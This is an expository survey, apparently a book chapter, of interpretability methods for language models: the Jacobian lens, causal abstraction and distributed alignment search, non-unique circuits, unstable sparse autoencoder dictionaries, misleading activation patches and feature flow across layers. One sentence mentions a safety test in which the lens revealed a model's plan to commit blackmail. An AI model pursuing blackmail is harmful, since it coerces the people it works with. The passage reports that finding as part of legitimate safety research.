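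Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found both failures when they compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They number layers by percentage of the model's depth. One prompt required the model to work out that a description referred to Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on and ranked "Mars" lower. In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input.

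### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained map with a measured one. Let h(ℓ,t) be the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The Jacobian ∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t) describes how a small change to this vector alters the final stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens uses its average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

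lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

This is the logit lens when J(ℓ) is the identity. In the Mars example, it gave "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The *J-Space* article reports that, on the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top reading from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens gave anything similar.

An example with a two-coordinate stream shows how the correction works. Suppose "Texas" points along (1, 0) at layer 10, and later blocks respond by adding (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The unembedding vector for "Texas" is also (0, 1). The logit lens takes the dot product of (1, 0) with (0, 1) and gets 0. Applying the Jacobian first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the dot product is 1. Like the edges of an attribution graph, these scores stay the same if we rotate the whole stream.

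The average is taken over a thousand 128-token sequences of text like that used in pretraining. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the final stream, but requires no training. With as few as ten prompts, the Jacobian lens did better than the other two at surfacing intermediate concepts. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the final block sometimes made the readings noisier.

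### Why the lens averages over contexts

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a direction generally leads the model to say with how the model uses it in that prompt. On a question about state capitals, strengthening "Texas" makes "Austin" more likely, so the Jacobian for that prompt partly maps "Texas" to "Austin". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, call averaging across prompts "the conceptual heart of the method" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

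Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote another of the invited commentaries, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). He explains why a derivative works better than a fitted map like the tuned lens. A fitted map predicts the final layer's contents from the current layer's, so when the current layer represents basketball, the map also picks up everything that later layers usually compute from basketball. The derivative instead describes the effect of an extra change to the current layer that is too small to set off that further processing.

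Linear regression and the average Jacobian can give very different weights. Suppose "Texas" is present with strength 1 in one context out of 100. Half of those contexts are about the state's capital, and in them a neuron copies the strength of "Texas" to "Austin". The skip connection carries "Texas" itself forward in every context. The regression gives "Austin" a weight of 0.5 for each unit of "Texas", because "Austin" follows half the time. The average Jacobian gives it only 0.005, because the neuron is active in one context out of 200. Both methods give "Texas" a weight of 1. The Jacobian for a single prompt about the capital would give "Texas" and "Austin" equal weights.

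The example also shows the limit of Nanda's explanation. A neuron that is already active does pass on a small change in its input. The average Jacobian suppresses such associations because most apply in few contexts, so one that held in nearly all text would still appear in the lens.

### Where the readings make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, readings from the Jacobian lens are coherent from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones switch to the token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues drew these boundaries from several statistics that change at similar depths. For example, the top reading at one token position starts to persist at nearby positions around layer 38, which suggests that the lens is picking up a topic and not just the current word.

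These statistics all come from the lens, so the first boundary could reflect the lens and not the model. To check, the researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, then varied the weights. In early layers, the stream moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly between them. That measurement didn't use the lens, so something in the model does change at this depth. The result doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers, and the researchers leave open the possibility that some exist there in a form the average Jacobian can't decode.

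To compare the lenses more systematically, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six sets. The gap was modest for two-step facts and word association, and substantial for poetry, arithmetic, spelling errors and translation. The tuned lens came last. At predicting the next token, however, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens was worst. A lens can therefore predict the output well while doing poorly at revealing the steps that lead to it.

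### Swapping a spider for an ant

A readable concept could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of W_U J(ℓ). Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The method finds the two coordinates that best describe the stream within the plane of these vectors, swaps them, and writes the result back:

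c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, recovers the coordinates even when the two vectors are not perpendicular. If the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.2 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the unstated middle concept for another of the same kind produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", such a swap changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6.

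Swapping a middle concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6". This fits a model that identifies the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. If the "spider" vector already contained some of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depths.

In a further experiment, the researchers found directions without the lens by averaging the stream over prompts that implied the same middle concept. They then split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original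 values. Later layers therefore depend on directions identified with the lens.

Unlike the reading, the swap involves a choice of geometry, because it uses the lens vectors, which are read vectors, as write vectors too. The high success rate suggests that the ordinary geometry works well enough here, but doesn't show that it is the best one.

Gurnee and colleagues also compare the concepts the lens finds to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but the evidence about coordinates doesn't depend on that comparison.

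### How the wrong coordinates can hide a connection

The Jacobian lens translates from a layer to the output, but a circuit also contains connections between intermediate layers. Oskin tested the effect of describing the two ends of such a connection in different coordinates. The test used the main 124-million-parameter model from the study of how many components a prediction needs.

Oskin first described the writing component by the tokens it promotes through the unembedding, and the reading component, in its own layer's coordinates, by the tokens that drive it. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02, as if the components weren't connected. When Oskin described both in the reading component's coordinates, the correlation rose to +0.28, and the connections beat a random control of the same size in 76 percent of cases. The correlation is still modest and comes from one small model,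 but the increase shows that a null result can come from how the components are described rather than from the network.

The reader's coordinates came from a table of each token's average vector at each layer. To build it, Oskin inserted each token at a fixed position in many different texts and averaged the vectors that reached the layer's MLP block. The table requires no training, like the average Jacobian, but it describes the vectors a layer receives for each token, while the Jacobian describes what the layer's contents lead the model to output.

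The same table makes individual neurons easier to label. Oskin measured which eight of 512 common tokens activated each neuron most, then tried to predict them from the neuron's read vector. Decoding the read vector through the unembedding recovered 7 percent of them, and decoding it against the layer's own table recovered about 59 percent, compared with 1.6 percent by chance. Part of the table's success is expected, because the dot product of a read vector with an average input is just the neuron's average input signal. This also explains why the unembedding is a poor choice, since a neuron at layer 5 never receives unembedding vectors. Even with the table, the method works only for a neuron's strongest inputs. When Oskin tried to predict the top 256 tokens instead of the top eight, the predictions were worse than chance.

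Another of Oskin's experiments limits how far we can take the argument. Oskin added a small vector to the stream at various depths and measured the cosine between that vector and the change it caused in the final stream. The cosine was about 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11, the last of the twelve layers numbered from zero. In both cases the added vector was still present in its original coordinates, but when it was added early, many later blocks had responded to it and added changes in other directions.

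A later block can read an earlier block's write without translation, so the read-write products in a circuit trace remain valid. Problems arise when a researcher labels the two ends of a connection separately and expects the labels to match, or merges two nodes because their directions look alike. The case for separate coordinates is therefore much stronger for naming and comparing features than for calculating the edges between them.

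### What an average Jacobian keeps

An average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. If one context turns a direction 90 degrees to the left and another turns it 90 degrees to the right, the average of the two Jacobians is zero, even though each has a strong effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* and show that it matters in practice. In four open models, the average Jacobian stretched its main directions by visibly different amounts than the Jacobians of single contexts did.

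They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J(ℓ)v is the product of three numbers:

‖J(ℓ)v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the final layer's response to a nudge along v. It is large for directions whose effects persist or grow through the layers. The second, ρ_τ(v), is 1 if the response is the same at every later token position, and smaller if the responses at different positions partly cancel. The third, ρ_c(v), measures agreement between contexts in the same way.

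A strong but inconsistent direction can therefore have a smaller product than a weaker, more consistent one. A response of 4 with consistencies of 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.5, while a response of 1 with consistencies of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.72. Ostrow and colleagues measured all three quantities on new text in the four models. The leading directions of the average Jacobian were more consistent than random ones in every model, and all three numbers declined steadily from the leading directions to later ones. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds where activations vary most, showed much less of this ordering, though some had responses about as large.

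The theory answers the objection by narrowing the lens's purpose. The average Jacobian isolates effects that are common to many prompts, though it is not a typical example of how the model processes a prompt. The theory also explains why lens vectors can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the activity in the stream (never more than 10 percent in Sonnet 4.5), since none of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along v.

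The drawback is that the lens can miss a concept whose effect depends on the context. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that includes "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process many features differently. A direction that promotes a word in ordinary text and suppresses it under such a rule could have an average effect close to zero. So we can't conclude that the model isn't using a concept just because the lens doesn't show it.

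### Concepts that need more than one token

The lens has one vector per token in the model's vocabulary, so it can only name a concept directly if the concept fits in a single token. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' safety tests, the lens showed a plan to commit blackmail as "black", and on another prompt it showed "photosynthesis" as "phot". In a test of 192 swaps between countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 gave the expected answer. The single-token limit probably explains some of the failures, most of which involved concepts that had barely registered in the lens before the swap. Number words did especially badly. The model may do small sums without using the lens's vectors for those words, or it may represent the numbers along different directions.

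As a partial solution, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that each stopped just before a given word, averaged the stream at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and whitened the result. On 126 two-step prompts, this lens found long words about as often as short ones, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on words with more tokens. But the template lens is built from what usually precedes a word, not from what causes the model to say it. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

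### Attempts to reproduce the results

An independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked, at each layer, the token the model would go on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian on more text didn't change the result for GPT-2 small.

The original study also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result doesn't contradict it. The Jacobian lens was also worse at anticipating the tokens one to five places further on, which is harder to dismiss because its average includes effects on later positions. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens has its clearest advantage. The safest conclusion is that the Jacobian lens's benefits may not extend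 to small models, and that it shouldn't be used to forecast text.

Nanda's replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia is closer to the original experiments. They built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and reproduced the results on translation and spelling errors, along with weaker versions of several others. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to either a mistake in the experiment or the weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the middle concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the prompts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were related by a simple vector, so the model didn't need two separate steps. The evidence for intermediate steps therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

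Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models keep some intermediate results in a shared form and that both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can find them. He expects the Jacobian lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested versions of their lens that counted only effects on the current token position. According to Nanda's review, these did only slightly better than the logit lens, and most of the full lens's advantage came from including later positions. A concept such as "basketball" may be useful several words from now without being a likely next word. If this explains the advantage, much of the improvement comes from measuring effects on more of the output, and less from correcting the directions at each layer. However, the tests may understate how much the correction helps, because they count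 a concept as found if it appears at any layer, and many concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues say that even the version limited to the current position gives better readings in earlier layers than the logit lens does.

### Why a sequence of readings is not a circuit

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. A person would do the sum in the same order. The researchers confirmed with activation patching that these depths matter to the answer, but the readings alone don't show that the model computed 42 from 21. Two parallel processes that finished at different depths could produce the same sequence.

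We can't settle this with the lens because J(ℓ) maps from a layer to the output, not from one feature to the next. We also can't get a map from layer 10 to layer 20 by combining the lenses for those two layers. On any one prompt, the Jacobian from layer 10 to the end is the Jacobian from layer 20 to the end times the one from layer 10 to layer 20. After averaging, this no longer holds in general, because the average of a product is usually not the product of the averages. To carry directions between two intermediate layers, a researcher has to measure a separate map for that pair.

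Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. Attribution graphs, which use frozen Jacobians to connect particular features on a single prompt, belong in the second. The two methods can be combined by applying the lens to a feature's write vector, so that the feature's node is labeled by its average effect on the model's output. The edges still come from the prompt being traced.

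## The case that the model does not determine one circuit

Researchers can use neurons, cross-layer features or lens vectors to give a readable account of how a model reached an answer, and experiments support each approach. Other circuits, with different parts or even a different algorithm, might pass the same experiments. If they do, a successful test shows that a trace is one acceptable description of the model, and the researchers' choice of parts and methods determines which description they find. Judging this argument requires a definition of what it means for a description to fit a network.

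### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction provides such a definition. Here, an algorithm is a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into values of those variables, and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Suppose a network receives four symbols and should answer "yes" if the symbols within each pair are equal in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. On the input (A, A, B, B), both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes". On (A, C, B, B), the first pair is unequal. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give its "first pair equal" variable the value from the second input,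 the answer becomes "no".

We then do the same to the network, copying over the part of its hidden state that is supposed to hold that variable. The intervention succeeds if the network also answers "no". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over many pairs of inputs. Activation patching is the same operation, usually without an explicit algorithm to predict the result.

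Early versions of the test assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Atticus Geiger and co-workers removed this assumption with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a rotation R under which the variable occupies the first k coordinates. For a hidden state h, it computes z = Rh, replaces the first k coordinates of z with those from the other input, and rotates back with Rᵀ. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, to make the outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher has to choose k in the original version, but a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it.

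DAS passes the rotation test, because if we rotate the hidden states by Q, the matrix RQᵀ does exactly what R did. But a perfect score doesn't show what the chosen coordinates represent. In one of the first experiments, DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another. Further analysis showed that this representation split into smaller parts that recorded which words were present.

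### Any algorithm, if the map is flexible enough

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if it can be any invertible function of a layer's hidden state. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
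2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

These are fairly mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the final layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

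The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each hidden state belongs to only one input, a flexible enough map can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map has to return a hidden state that leads the network to the algorithm's new answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map itself has then carried out the algorithm, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network works.

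The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". Their algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names recur. They used a reversible neural network as the flexible map.

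With this map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because untrained models violate its fifth assumption. An eight-layer map also matched the 410-million-parameter model nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

The choice of map can also change conclusions about where a variable is. In a small network trained on the four-symbol task, the flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at all three layers, but rotations matched it much less well at the third layer than at the earlier ones. A researcher using only rotations might conclude that the network had finished using those variables by the third layer.

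### Counting circuits in a small network

The case against a unique circuit doesn't require such powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The paper lists 56 formulas of limited depth that build XOR from simpler steps. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

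They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. For each one, they counted the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron consistently with its activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose interchange interventions matched. Both algorithms had perfect placements in the network, 159 in total.

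Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left fewer neurons idle, but the reduction levelled off at about four functions.

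These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a perfect circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra neuron can count as two. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which should rule out many candidates, but it also has vastly more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all.

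### Evidence from language models

Several studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task fixed. The search found circuits that had different components but could replace one another. If this is typical, two researchers may draw different diagrams of what is functionally the same mechanism.

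*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices a researcher makes during the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two studies changed different things, so both may be right, but the second suggests that the researcher's choices can affect the substance of an explanation as well as its details.

Finding different circuits for one task may also be correct, because the model may use several mechanisms for what we regard as a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of the same task could share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant often explained another poorly. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looking for a circuit in each group. Tracing one prompt at a time, as attribution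 graphs do, also avoids mixing mechanisms from different prompts.

Even for a single question, there can be more than one circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as a circuit, from three families of language models, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so a neuron circuit for a confident answer is more likely to be the only one.

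### Dictionaries that depend on the seed and the size

Attribution graphs seem to avoid part of this problem. If two researchers use the same dictionary and the same rules for freezing and pruning, they will get the same graph, because a formula determines every edge. But if each researcher trained their own dictionary, the dictionaries might differ.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by read vectors and matching by write vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

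Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings, so each training run misses some interpretable features.

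The amount of instability depends on the method. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active per token were less consistent than an older type that penalises the sum of the activations. Earlier studies found that small dictionaries of the older type shared over 90 percent of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. The effect of dictionary size is evidence against the idea that scaling up will reveal the model's one true set of features.

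Changing the size of a dictionary also changes the features themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

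Larger SAEs also merge features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination. It then describes the same square with a single active feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but it has no feature for "blue", even if the model computes colour separately from shape.

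Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the write vectors of a large SAE with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into more general ones, including science, famous people and Germany. The general features resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on the model. They accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the write vectors, so they do not fully describe many of the large SAE's features. Still, a circuit that passes through one "Einstein" node when traced with the large SAE could pass through several nodes when traced with a small one.

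Neither study traced circuits or tested transcoders, so they don't show how much a finished graph would change with a different dictionary. Two dictionaries with few features in common could still give graphs that people would summarise in the same words. But a claim that depends on one feature, or on the number of nodes in a path, is hard to defend unless it also holds with a second dictionary.

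### A patch that creates the variable it is looking for

We normally use interventions to decide between rival descriptions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that an intervention along a learned direction can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it.

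Suppose x is 1 and we patch in the value from a run where x was 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, so the patch adds 2 to both units. The hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the run where x was 5. This direction appears to carry x only because the patch takes the difference from the first unit, which is idle, and uses it to change the output through the second, which is otherwise inactive.

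MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a stream with 768 dimensions, so changes in at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0 percent means no change and more than 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

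| What they patched | Neurons of the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "later steps" means the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name. All three patches there had similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carries the name order. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a component that later steps cannot read, and patching all the neurons together slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence, because a direction that works in a random MLP isn't evidence of what the trained one learned.

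Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that the output ignores, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a correct answer. The output drops because the remaining vector is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as ordinary patching requires, the output is 5 again. But rescaling the suspect direction also restores the output to 5, so the test can't distinguish the two in this example.

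Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's top predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failed search rather than the discovery of a misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the prediction.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the network has one correct mechanism that a patch could misidentify. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the suspect direction look like the genuine one. They argue that a similar change of basis in a real model would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which do different jobs. Wu and colleagues accept that one network can implement several abstractions at once and do not consider this an illusion. The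 practical lesson for tracing is to intervene in the residual stream where possible and to check what the unmodified model does. For example, an attribution score would have given the toy network's second unit exactly zero, because that unit was never active.

### How far the replies go

The simplest defence against Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the match with a rotation improved as the model's performance improved and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as a measure of what the model has learned should. However, the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. The restriction also assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which we might want to test. It doesn't solve the problem of unstable dictionaries or the patching problem,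 since both arise with linear methods.

Requiring a map to work on new inputs is a stronger defence. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues call for a similar test of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. But testing on new inputs doesn't rule out every misleading result. Makelov and colleagues measured their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and it still had its effect.

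Choosing the simplest circuit is less reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Either node alone reproduces the output, so there are two equally simple circuits, each missing half the mechanism. Changing one node at a time resolves the ambiguity. If the input is on and we switch A off, B keeps the full network's output on, but the circuit containing only A predicts that the output will go off. The circuit containing only B fails in the same way when we switch B off. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly every time.

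Both small circuits would also fail the completeness test that Arora and colleagues used for neuron circuits, because the part each one leaves out can produce the answer on its own. These tests help when the rival circuits use the same parts. Dictionaries are harder to compare, and their training favors simplicity, which can merge features, as with the blue square.

We can also accept that a model has several correct descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because an interpretation depends on the level of detail we choose, and even the circuit counts as a trivial interpretation. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

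This reply works well for descriptions at different levels of detail. A graph with one "Texas" node and a graph with twenty neurons in its place can both be right. The reply works less well for the XOR networks, where Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and still found explanations that named different intermediate steps. To accept all of these explanations, we would have to give up the idea that a circuit identifies the steps the network takes, and value it only for predicting and controlling the output.

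But rival circuits for a language model sometimes predict different results for the same intervention. For example, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku rules out any graph of the Dallas prompt that has no path through "Texas", whichever dictionary produced the graph.

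## How far features keep their direction from layer to layer

Before merging two "Texas" nodes at different layers, a researcher needs to know how far a concept's direction normally moves between those layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) states that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports that a concept's direction turns by more than 70 degrees on average over the layers where the concept forms. These findings could both be true of the same model, because the first is based on comparisons between nearby layers and the second on comparisons across longer stretches.

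### Matching features between neighbouring layers

One approach is to use a separate SAE for each layer and look for each feature's counterpart in the next. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and measured how strongly the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers correlated. They say a feature "passes through" if its activations correlate at 0.95 or above with those of some feature in the next layer. A feature with no such partner in the next layer "disappears", and one with no such partner in the previous layer is new.

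Some features passed through many layers. A chain of features for panic and fear ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 or more at every step. But more than half the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and that share rose to 80 percent in the later layers. Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names.

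These figures are based only on when features are active, so a feature whose direction turned by 90 degrees would still count as passing through if it stayed active on the same tokens. Some of the turnover may also come from the SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found that even when two SAEs are trained on the same layer, many features in one have no match in the other. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were hidden in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them there, but the next SAE might have split them or merged them with others.

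Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match features by direction instead, which requires no text. Their method, SAE Match, pairs the features of layer A one to one with those of layer B. In its simplest form, it chooses the pairing π that minimises

Σ_i ‖d_A(i) − d_B(π(i))‖²

where d_A(i) is the write vector of feature i at layer A. Before matching, they multiply each write vector by its feature's activation threshold and divide the read vector by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but puts the write vectors on the scale of the stream at that layer, which grows with depth.

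"Mechanistic Permutability" applied SAE Match to Gemma 2 2B and used a language model to compare the descriptions of paired features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but the number rose after that. Features matched from layers 10, 12 and 20 to later layers gradually became less similar in meaning, but the similarity remained substantial for about five layers. The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to the SAEs, which differed widely there in how many features were active per token. Laptev and colleagues cite this study for their statement that most features stay relatively unchanged, but its results support that only for later layers and short distances.

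Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They took the features active at one layer, relabelled them as their matches in the next, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But reconstructing the earlier layer's state and passing it on without matching worked as well or better. The test therefore shows that a single late layer changes the residual stream little, and is weak evidence that the matches are correct.

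Features with similar directions tend to have similar meanings. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the descriptions of matched features across layers. Pairs with very similar directions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.682, versus 0.157 for pairs with weakly similar directions. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, at 0.61 versus 0.32.

### Where a feature comes from

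A one-to-one pairing has to give every feature a partner, even one that has just formed. Laptev and colleagues drop this requirement. For a feature with write vector f, they choose the feature in another dictionary with the closest direction:

j = argmax_k (f · d_k)

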